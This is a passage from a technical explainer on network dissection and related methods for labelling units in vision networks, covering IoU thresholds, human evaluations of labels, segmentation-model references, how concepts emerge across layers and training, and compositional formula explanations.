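| 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 12.5% | 4% | 8% |
| 25% | 2% | 4% |

The lower limit matters for small or rare objects. In *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) count about 32,300 images in the three collections that supplied Broden's objects and parts. An object that appears in 491 of these images, the average for Broden, and fills 2 percent of each would cover only 0.03 percent of the pixels. Since a unit's masks must cover 0.5 percent of the data set, their intersection over union with that object could be at most about 6 percent, even if they covered the object completely.

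All these limits are approximate for the 2017 method. Nobody marked textures in the ADE photographs, so the sums for a texture include only images that have at least one texture label, and the other categories work the same way. A unit's masks may cover much more or less than 0.5 percent of such a subset. If a unit activated only on the 5,640 texture images, for example, its masks would cover about 5.6 percent of their pixels, and the limit for a common texture would be eleven times higher than in the table. Activating on lamps in the ADE photographs also doesn't lower a unit's score for "striped", because those photographs are left out of the sums.

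Enlarging the maps also slightly changes the share of values above the threshold. In the 4-by-4 map from the earlier interpolation example, 12.5 percent of the original entries exceeded the threshold, compared with 14 percent of the points in the enlarged map. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, gives slightly different results from the original because it enlarges the maps differently.

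### How much depends on the two thresholds?

Zhou and colleagues varied the activation threshold for AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 0.25 percent to 4 percent of positions. Below 0.5 percent, network dissection identified fewer objects. With looser thresholds, more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions. At the strict threshold, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown".

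They chose the strict threshold because it brings out what is specific about each unit. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting label describes a unit's highest values, not its general behaviour. Part of the shift towards large regions also follows from the arithmetic above. At 4 percent, q / p never falls below 0.04, so no concept is too large to pass.

*GAN Dissection* (2018), which applies the method to networks that generate images, replaces the fixed share with a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept. It chooses the threshold so that whether the unit's activation at a pixel exceeds it is most informative about whether that pixel belongs to the concept. This removes the fixed ceiling, but a unit's activation region can then differ for every concept.

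The second threshold, the IoU cut-off of 0.04, has drawn more criticism. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls it "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues never explain it. Even their best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and the selected units on their project page score from 0.058 to 0.293.

Bau and colleagues say that the exact threshold does not affect their main results, because a different threshold changes how many units count as detectors but not the order of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it does not show whether a particular unit with a score of 0.05 deserves its label.

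If a unit's masks covered 0.5 percent of the pixels and were scattered at random, their expected IoU with any concept, however large, would be below 0.5 percent. The 4 percent cut-off is at least eight times that, so passing it is good evidence that the unit and the concept are related, though the unit can still miss most of the concept.

The IoU of a unit's best concept is also likely to be slightly too high, because Bau and colleagues used the same images to choose the concept and to measure its IoU. *Net2Vec*, which searches for the best unit for each concept, avoids this by choosing the unit on one set of images and scoring it on another.

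### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels for units in the AlexNet trained on Places205 against human descriptions. In the earlier labelling work, three people had described each unit. Where the three agreed, the researchers used the most common description, and otherwise the one whose writer was most confident. Other workers then judged whether each description was valid, and the comparison included only units whose descriptions passed.

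For each of these units, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, together with a word or phrase. They voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Phrases from people and labels from network dissection appeared in random order, and raters did not know which was which.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
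| Human descriptions judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels and 82 percent of the human ones. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak automatic result in the first layer to Broden's vocabulary, which has few concepts that fit the simple patterns found there. The program has to choose a label from that vocabulary, while a person can write a description such as "diagonal lines".

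The overall figure for the fifth layer also combines very different results for different kinds of concept. For the 114 units that people described as objects, raters accepted 75 percent of the automatic labels and 90 percent of the human ones. For the 23 texture units, they accepted 39 percent of the automatic labels and 96 percent of the human ones. Automatic labels did better only for scenes, at 86 percent compared with 81 percent, but there were only 21 scene units.

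Network dissection and people sometimes described the same pattern differently. Network dissection labelled one unit in the fourth layer "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". Neither label is simply wrong, because a crosswalk consists of parallel lines and a façade full of windows looks chequered.

The 71 percent is not an accuracy rate for the whole layer, for two reasons. First, the comparison leaves out the 62 fifth-layer units for which people had no valid description, and the program's labels for those may well be worse. Second, raters saw only the regions that activated each unit most. As in the 2014 study, they could tell when a label did not fit those regions, but not when the unit failed to respond to most examples of the labeled concept. This also favored the human descriptions, because people had written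 them after looking at the same kind of strongly activating images, while the program's labels had to fit the whole data set.

### Replacing the human outlines with a model

In 2020, Bau and colleagues stopped using Broden's hand-drawn outlines directly and began using a segmentation model built by Xiao and colleagues to mark the concepts in each image. They compare the unit's masks with the model's output. According to the project page, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, they made the change so that they could test a network on the kind of images it was trained on, and could also test networks that generate images, whose images nobody has marked by hand.

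The first reason matters because unfamiliar images can produce strange labels. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) took a network trained to distinguish bird species and tested it on photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes that Broden draws on. One of the labels for the network's highest activations was "pool table", a concept unrelated to birds, with an IoU of 0.328. That is higher than any score on Bau and colleagues' project page.

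The new version writes the IoU formula with probabilities, which is equivalent to dividing the numerator and denominator by the total number of pixels. The activation threshold rises from 0.5 to 1 percent, while the IoU cut-off stays at 4 percent, so the ceiling now excludes only concepts that cover more than 25 percent of the pixels. The ceiling is also closer to exact than before, because the model can check every image for every concept without separate subsets.

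Most of the 1,825 concepts are halves of objects. The model recognises 335 objects, 25 materials and 11 colours, and the paper adds 1,452 object parts. These add up to 1,823, two fewer than the total the paper gives elsewhere. To find units that specialise in parts, Bau and colleagues drew a box around each object and treated its top, bottom, left and right halves as four extra concepts, which makes 1,340 for the 335 objects. Without the halves, fewer than 500 concepts remain, compared with 1,197 in Broden. The list also no longer includes scenes or textures.

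### What happens when the model is wrong?

The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU against human outlines is 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. These figures match those Xiao and colleagues report for a model trained on a cleaned-up version of Broden, so much of the old labelling carries over into the new reference.

The 23.4 percent sounds worse than the model looks in practice because it gives every object the same weight, so rare objects pull it down. The same model assigns the right object to 77 percent of pixels, but most of those pixels belong to common things that fill much of the image, such as walls and sky. Xiao and colleagues kept any object that appeared in at least 50 images and covered at least 50,000 pixels in total, about the area of one 224 by 224 photograph, and a model can't learn much from so little. Labels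 for common objects are therefore probably more reliable than labels for rare ones, though a single average doesn't show how reliable any particular label is.

The model's mistakes can push a unit's score in either direction. In the earlier example, the unit's masks had 5,000 pixels, the concept had 20,000, and 1,500 were in both. Here is what different mistakes would do to the IoU:

| What the model marks as the concept | Pixels marked | Overlap with the unit | IoU |
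|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right pixels | 20,000 | 1,500 | 6.4% |
| A random half of the right pixels | 10,000 | 750 | 5.3% |
| Half of the right pixels, including all those the unit finds | 10,000 | 1,500 | 11.1% |
| The right pixels and 10,000 wrong ones, none in the unit's masks | 30,000 | 1,500 | 4.5% |
| The right pixels and 10,000 wrong ones, including all 3,500 of the unit's errors | 30,000 | 5,000 | 16.7% |

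The segmentation model's mistakes can raise a unit's score if the unit shares them, while unrelated mistakes lower the score and could push a good match below the cut-off. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because the segmentation model is also a convolutional network, and its training started from weights learned on ImageNet. If the unit and the segmentation model both tend to overlook unusual lamps, or both mistake a white vase for a lamp, the unit will seem to match "lamp" better than it does.

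One way to check a unit's label is to use image labels that do not come from the segmentation model. Bau and colleagues tested whether the activation of a unit labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0 percent, could pick out the airplane classes in ImageNet, and it largely could. This supports the label for that unit but does not show how often the segmentation model mislabels other units.

La Rosa and Gilpin labelled 512 units of a scene classifier twice on the same ADE20K photographs, once with human outlines and once with outlines from a different segmentation model. Their procedure differs from that of Bau and colleagues because a label can combine up to three concepts and they labelled five ranges of activation separately. For the highest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones, so using the model's outlines did not lower the average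 score.

The labels changed much more. For the highest activations, which are the ones network dissection relies on, the two versions had only 56 percent of their labels in common. Some differences came from errors that La Rosa and Gilpin found easy to spot by looking at the images, such as vertical tanks that the model marked as arcade machines. More often, the two versions had different names for much the same thing, such as "CD player" and "video player", or the list had no word for the pattern that activated the unit.

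## Which concepts do units come to match, and why those?

In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, more units match objects than any other kind of concept. Objects that help tell scenes apart tend to be matched by more units than objects that are merely common. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in 2014, and later work has compared it across layers, networks and stages of training.

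### Lamps in one network, dogs in the other

The last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places205 has 256 units. Zhou and colleagues counted 115 that do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. Several units can detect the same object. For example, 15 respond to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. Units that detect the same object respond to different versions of it. The units for people, for instance, respond to figures of different sizes or to people doing different things. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 units do not detect objects because the network had not finished learning, or because it uses textures and parts alongside objects.

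In the same layer of the ImageNet copy, 15 units responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. This is much less surprising, since the concepts in this layer tend to follow the network's labels, which include many breeds of dog. But the ImageNet copy had fewer object units overall than the scene network, even though only the ImageNet copy had objects as labels. It had more units for object parts and for simple elements and colours.

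The two networks differ mostly in their later layers. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both, roughly half from ImageNet and half showing scenes, and listed the 100 images that activated each layer most. At the second layer, the ImageNet network's top 100 included 55 images from ImageNet, and the scene network's included 47. At the last layer before the output, the numbers were 78 and 24.

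### Common objects or useful ones?

A scene classifier might develop lamp units because lamps appear in many photographs, or because lamps help distinguish bedrooms from other rooms. To compare these explanations, Zhou and colleagues used the SUN database, which has 8,220 photographs from the same 205 scene categories, with the objects outlined by hand.

They first counted how often each object appears in SUN and compared this with the number of units that detect it. The correlation was 0.54. They then measured how well each object alone identifies each scene category, and counted the categories for which it was the most informative. The correlation between this count and the number of units was 0.84. Based on the squared correlations, frequency accounts for 29 percent of the variation in the number of units and the category count accounts for 71 percent.

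The second measure comes from the hand-drawn outlines, not the network, so the agreement is not circular. But the two explanations overlap, because an object must be fairly common to be the best clue to many scenes. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much of the 0.84 agreement would remain among equally common objects.

They also tested which objects the classifier's answer depends on. Starting from a correctly classified photograph, they removed one piece at a time, always choosing the piece whose removal lowered the score for the correct scene least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. What remained was close to the least the network needed. In one version of the experiment, the pieces were the hand-outlined objects from SUN:

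| Scene | Share of simplified images that kept each object |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The wall, for example, is common, but the network can usually do without it. However, this version could only remove whole objects, so it can't show that objects matter more than textures or layout. In another version, a program divided the photographs into regions without using object labels, and the simplified bedrooms still usually contained the bed region. Neither version shows that the network recognises the bed through a bed unit.

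Usefulness would also explain why some units match objects that aren't among the training labels. The VGG-16 that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020 has an airplane unit, and its training labels include airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. An airplane in a photograph is good evidence for any of these five scenes, although photographs of them don't always contain one.

### Do units match parts of objects?

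If units come to match concepts that are useful for the network's task, a network trained to recognise objects should have units for distinctive parts, such as wheels and heads. Some recognition systems have relied on this idea. In *Neural Activation Constellations*, Simon and Rodner (2015) treated every unit in a late layer as a possible part detector. For each photograph, they computed the gradient of the unit's average output with respect to the pixels and took the pixel with the largest value as the location of the unit's part. They then selected units whose locations kept a stable arrangement across photographs of the same class. They cropped the photographs around those locations and gave the crops to a classifier along with the whole image.

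The method worked well on a collection of 200 bird species:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy with AlexNet | Accuracy with VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 52.2% | 71.9% |
| With crops from randomly chosen units | 60.3% | 79.4% |
| With crops from units in a stable arrangement | 68.5% | 81.0% |

With VGG-19, a slightly deeper network than VGG-16, randomly chosen units gave most of the improvement, so the crops were useful even when nobody had checked that the units matched a consistent part of the bird. Simon and Rodner list the assumption that one unit corresponds to one part as a limitation.

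Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption directly. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then trained further to detect objects, and compared its units with 105 hand-marked parts of 16 kinds of object. Their procedure was deliberately generous:

1. Crop each photograph to a single object, so that nothing in the background can activate the unit. The photographs were ones the network had seen in training.
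2. Treat every peak in a unit's activation map as a detection, and draw a box the size of the receptive field around it.
3. Adjust the box with a regressor, a small model trained to predict the outline of the part from the position of the peak and the activations around it.
4. Count the detection as correct if its IoU with a marked part is at least 0.4.
5. Search for the combination of units that detects the part best.

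They scored the detections by average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most examples of the part with few false alarms. For the best single unit in the fifth layer, the average over all parts was 6.1 percent without the regressor and 19.0 percent with it. Combining units raised the average to 24.2 percent. Gonzalez-Garcia and his co-authors said a part "emerged" if its best combination of units scored above 30 percent, and 34 of the 105 parts did.

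Even some of those 34 may score well mainly because of the regressor. With the regressor, a single unit in the first layer, where units respond to edges and colours, scored 73 percent for the body of a bottle and 48.7 percent for the torso of a horse. A bottle's body takes up most of a photograph cropped to the bottle, so almost any peak is enough to predict the body's location. The results for small parts are more convincing. One unit in the fifth layer scored 58.2 percent for people's heads, and no combination scored higher.

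The units did much better on a looser test that ignored false alarms. For 71 of the 105 parts, some combination of units found more than half of the examples. Many units thus activate on a part but also on plenty of other things.

### Large parts or useful parts?

To measure how useful a part is, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked it out and recorded how far the score for the correct object fell. Useful parts had higher average precision, with a correlation of 0.65. But large parts also had higher average precision (0.70), and useful parts tended to be large (0.87). The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates what remains of the link with usefulness once size is held constant:

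```
   0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87
-------------------------  ≈  0.12
√((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²))
```

Because the published figures are rounded, this value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.2, so the correlations alone are weak evidence for usefulness. The exceptions to the rule about size are better evidence. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads are all distinctive, and they score around 60 percent even though each covers only about 20 percent of the object.

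Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then counted how many units match any part. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator looked at the ten photographs that activated the unit most and decided whether at least seven showed the same thing. On average, 7 percent of units matched a part of the object, 3 percent matched a background such as grass, and 10 percent matched something else, often a colour or texture. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify.

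The 7 percent can't be compared directly with the 2014 result, in which about 60 percent of units had a precision above 75 percent. The 2014 workers saw each unit's top images from the whole collection, whereas these annotators saw its top images of cars, then of cats, and so on. A unit that responds only to wheels would count as a match for cars and a failure for cats. Because the 7 percent is an average over 16 kinds of object, the share of units that match a part of at least one kind must be higher.

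The amount and kind of training also affected how well units matched parts. These are the average scores for the best combinations in several copies of AlexNet:

| Training | Third layer | Fourth layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then object detection | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| ImageNet only | 20.0% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| Places205 only | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Object detection only | 14.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |

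Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that a network seems to learn parts to the degree that its task requires them. The first three rows fit this conclusion, but the last does not, because the network trained only to detect objects scored about the same as the scene network. They attribute this to the detection network's small training set, so a network may still not learn a useful part if it is trained on too few examples.

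### From colours to objects

The concepts also change from layer to layer. The longer account of network dissection by Zhou and colleagues sorts the units of the scene-trained AlexNet by type, leaving out those for which people had no valid description:

| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
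| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours are the largest group in the first layer, textures in the second, and objects from the third onwards. The fourth layer has slightly more object units than the fifth, but it also has more units overall (384 compared with 256). The share of units that match objects rises from 33 percent in the fourth layer to 45 percent in the fifth.

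The 2020 study of VGG-16 shows a similar change within the last group of layers. Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts the units in each layer match:

| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of the last group (conv5_1) | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Last convolutional layer (conv5_3) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Both layers have 512 units, so width can't explain the increase in objects. Parts were most numerous in the earlier layer, which makes sense if later units combine parts into objects, although the counts alone don't show that they do. (Most of the "parts" in this study are halves of objects.)

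### Architecture, width and dropout

Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers suggest that deeper networks have more interpretable units, but the networks also differ in width. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 256 units, and VGG-16's has 512. VGG had the most unique detectors per unit.

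To test width more directly, the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, and the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or more concepts may not help it classify scenes. Because the experiment changed the upper layers as well as the width, it does not show how much of the initial increase in detectors came from width alone.

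Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, so that later layers can't depend too heavily on any one of them. A copy of AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, though its accuracy fell only from 50.0 to 49.2 percent. Three copies that started from different random weights had similar numbers of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors. This matters for whether single units are the right thing to label.

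### What the network trains on

Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2017 as the 2014 study did, which is that a scene contains several objects, so detecting many of them is useful. Training on other kinds of labels can also produce many object detectors, as it did in a small ResNet that Zhou and colleagues trained to help write captions for photographs.

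By contrast, copies of AlexNet trained with self-supervision had many texture detectors but few object detectors. In self-supervised training, the task comes from the images or videos themselves and needs no human labels. Early examples include putting shuffled pieces of a photograph back in order and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame.

The exceptions mostly fit the training tasks. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, since its input contained no colour. The one trained on sound had some units for objects, and recognising people and cars would help it predict the sounds they make. These explanations are plausible, but Bau and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

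When Zhou and colleagues reused each network's last convolutional layer for new classification tasks, networks with more object detectors also tended to do better. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters in this comparison, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two kinds of training.

### When do the concepts appear?

Some selectivity exists before training. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* measured how units in networks with random weights responded to ImageNet photographs, and found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 classes. Units selective for the gazania, a flower, responded more weakly when the researchers scrambled the picture, so they were not reacting only to small patches of it. A unit counts as selective here if it responds more to one class than to others, which is a much easier test than matching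 an object's outline. Still, usefulness for a task can't explain these units, because the networks had not been trained on one.

In the scene-trained AlexNet, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is roughly one pass through the 2.4 million photographs. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units in the last convolutional layer generally match textures or materials first and objects later. Some units did change, including one that matched roads before cars and another that matched roads before airplanes. A third already matched snowy mountains at step 2,446.

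They also took trained networks and continued training them on the other collection, which is called fine-tuning. When they moved from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept, and in the opposite direction 135 did. Among the 117 units that changed in the move to Places, the old and new concepts were often visually similar:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
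|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing obvious | 8 |

One unit that had responded to white dogs came to respond to waterfalls. Two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which are useful for recognising scenes such as pastures and corrals. Both the new task and what a unit matched before therefore influence what it comes to match. The fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, so a network's task and accuracy do not determine which concept each unit matches.

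### Newer self-supervised networks

More recent self-supervised networks are better at separating objects, although it is less clear that single units are responsible. The best-known, DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3, are vision transformers trained to produce consistent outputs for different crops of the same photograph. Transformers don't have convolutional units. The closest equivalent is a single dimension, meaning one fixed place in the list of numbers the network computes for each image patch.

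*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares single dimensions in DINOv2 with those in a transformer of the same design trained on ImageNet labels. It tests how well each dimension separates photographs of, say, cats from other photographs. The score is the chance that a random cat photograph ranks above a random photograph of something else, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here are five of the twelve concepts:

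| Concept | Best dimension, DINOv2 | Best dimension, trained on labels | Dimensions above 0.70, DINOv2 | Dimensions above 0.70, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primate | 0.819 | 0.808 | 30 | 107 |
| Cat | 0.780 | 0.807 | 26 | 48 |
| Furniture | 0.749 | 0.729 | 2 | 6 |
| Dog | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0 | 8 |
| Vehicle | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0 | 3 |

DINOv2 had at least one dimension above 0.70 for nine of the twelve concepts, compared with eleven for the label-trained network. The paper concludes that training on labels increases the selectivity of single dimensions but does not create it. The test favours the label-trained network, since the concepts are groups of the classes that network learned to separate. The test also uses whole photographs and ignores location, so its results are not comparable with the 2017 counts of object detectors.

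Objects stand out more clearly when researchers use all the dimensions together. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that the patches most similar to a given patch tend to lie on the same object. However, *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026) reports that the newer DINOv2 and DINOv3 score far below the original DINO on three standard tests of finding objects without labels. It attributes this gap to a small set of directions that dominates the similarities between patches, and scaling those directions down closes most of it.

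The change from colours to objects also appears in transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features from every layer of DINOv2 and two other transformers, and generally found colours and lines in early layers and objects in later ones. The training task also seems to matter. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found concepts for perspective, depth and the tilt of the image that were active in DINOv2 but not in the other networks it studied. These concepts would help a network trained to match different views of the same photograph.

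Both these papers study features from sparse autoencoders rather than single dimensions. In the 2025 study of all layers, people rated these features easier to interpret than the network's own neurons in every layer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found a similar difference in DINOv3 by generating four pictures for each neuron or feature. The pictures for a single neuron often had little in common; one might show a texture and another a fragment of an object.

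## How are units described that respond to several things, or to something with no label?

Network dissection gives each unit one concept from a fixed list. This works for a unit that responds only to lamps, but some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit that activates on dog faces and on cupcakes. If half of its activation region lies on dogs and half on cupcakes, the label "dog" has a precision of at most 50 percent, and network dissection counts every cupcake as an error. Another unit in the paper responds to splashes of water, which have no clear equivalent on the list.

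Researchers first tried to describe units that respond to several things, or to something with no label, by combining the listed concepts into formulas. Later methods let the user write the list of concepts or did not use marked regions.

### Joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe each unit with a logical formula that combines concepts. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, AND keeps only the pixels with both labels, and AND NOT removes the pixels of a concept. They compute the unit's mask with the same 0.5 percent threshold as network dissection and choose the formula that has the highest IoU with this mask.

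Suppose a unit's mask has 5,000 pixels. The label "dog" covers 8,000 pixels, 1,500 of them in the mask. "Cake" covers 4,000, with 1,200 in the mask, and "accordion" covers 100, with 30 in the mask. No pixel has more than one of these labels.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 8,000 | 1,500 | 11,500 | 13.0% |
| cake | 4,000 | 1,200 | 7,800 | 15.4% |
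| dog OR cake | 12,000 | 2,700 | 14,300 | 18.9% |
| dog OR cake OR accordion | 12,100 | 2,730 | 14,370 | 19.0% |

OR adds the new concept's overlap to the top of the fraction and the rest of its pixels to the bottom. If the new concept shares no pixels with the formula, the score rises whenever:

```
hit rate of the new concept  >  IoU / (1 + IoU)
```

Here, IoU is the score before the addition. If a formula scores 5.9 percent, adding a concept raises the score when the concept's hit rate is above 5.6 percent, so a concept can enter the formula even if the unit misses 94 percent of its pixels. Removing pixels with AND NOT raises the score when their hit rate is below that same level, which is how one unit got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

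Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts allow about 15 billion formulas of three concepts, too many to score one by one. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every other concept with OR, AND and AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with 1,105 concepts. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The labels also became more distinctive. With single concepts, 15 units had the label "pool table". The share of labels that belonged to just one unit rose from 42 percent with single concepts to 97 percent with formulas of up to three.

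### When does a longer formula only fit the data?

The increase in IoU is weak evidence that the formulas are right. The search can always keep a shorter formula, so allowing longer ones can't lower the best score. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that length alone can inflate IoU, and they report other measures beside it. These are their averages for a ResNet-18, using the terms precision and hit rate for what they call activation coverage and detection accuracy:

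| Label | IoU | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Up to three concepts | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Precision hardly changed. Even with three concepts, an average of 85 percent of a unit's activation region lay outside its label.

Rare concepts are the most likely to enter a formula by accident. A concept that appears in only two photographs can reach a high hit rate through one strong activation, and searching through 1,105 concepts gives many opportunities for this to happen. Scoring the formula on photographs left out of the search would show which of its terms still match the unit's activations.

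Some formulas are convincing because their terms have something in common that the search did not select for. Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raises the IoU to 0.17, and eight of the ten are sports grounds, including a volleyball court, a baseball field and a tennis court. The search compares only pixels, not the meanings of the words, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three objects in the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

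Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 31 percent of the units to be polysemantic. They sorted the 88 others into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words are related in meaning, such as several kinds of tower.
- 28 had unrelated words but a shared visual feature, such as the rails.
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.

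The 28 are the doubtful cases, because people can find something in common between most objects if they look hard enough. A stricter reader would count more polysemantic units.

A better test is to use the formula to predict how the network will classify a new picture. One unit raises the network's score for "clean room", and according to its formula, it also responds to ice and igloos. Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The picture did not have this effect across the other networks they tried, so they regard the link as a quirk of this one. The result supports including igloos in this unit's formula, but they picked the example by hand, so it does not show how often such predictions succeed.

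### What do weaker activations match?

All these labels describe only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's values. La Rosa and colleagues divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with K-means, a standard method for grouping similar numbers, and search for a separate formula of up to three concepts for each range. Five searches per unit would have been slow, so they added a quick estimate that rules out most formulas before exact scoring. In a test on single searches, the estimate reduced the number of formulas scored exactly from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time from over an hour to less than two minutes.

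| Range of activations | Average IoU | Share of units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

Default labels are combinations of common colours and backgrounds, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues chose the name because untrained networks, whose activations carry no learned information, get this kind of label in every activation range. The lowest activations in the trained network also get default labels, so they seem not to match any particular concept.

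Those uninformative labels have the highest IoU in the table because the low range and the common colours both cover a lot of pixels. Two unrelated regions that each cover half of all the pixels have an expected IoU of about 33 percent. The usual cut-off of 4 percent is therefore meaningless for such large regions, and scores from different ranges can't be compared.

In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, the default labels were most common in the middle range, at 95 percent of units, and rare at both ends. So the uninformative activations are the ones close to zero, whether or not they are the lowest.

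In networks with a ReLU, higher activation ranges often have more specific labels. Unit 455, for example, matches streets in increasingly specific settings. Other units match unrelated things in different ranges, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks for unit 368. After reading the labels of 128 units, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85 percent to be polysemantic. This is compatible with the 31 percent that Mu and Andreas found, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels in all the ranges were related. Both figures also depend on personal judgement, as La Rosa and colleagues point out for theirs.

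### How often does beam search miss the best formula?

Beam search can discard a concept too early. "White" and "table" may each match a unit poorly, while the pixels that are both white and part of a table match it well. If neither concept is among the best matches at the first step, the search never tests the combination.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid this by using the concepts' pixel counts to calculate the highest and lowest IoU that the best completion of each unfinished formula could have. They discard an unfinished formula only if its upper limit is below another's lower limit, so the best formula is never discarded. The guarantee applies to a given list of concepts and a maximum formula length, which was three in their tests.

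They compared the results with beam search on Broden, whose labels can overlap:

| Network | Units for which the formulas differed | Average IoU of those units, beam search | Average IoU of those units, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains in IoU are tiny, so beam search is good enough for measuring how well formulas fit. It is less reliable for deciding what a unit responds to, because when the formulas differed, they usually named different concepts (in 73 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the network). If two formulas name different concepts and score 0.039 and 0.041, the higher score is weak evidence of what the unit responds to, even if no other formula can score higher.

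Some formulas had the same score but implied different things about a unit. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which implies that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. No photograph in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data can't test this implication. The exact method returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without it.

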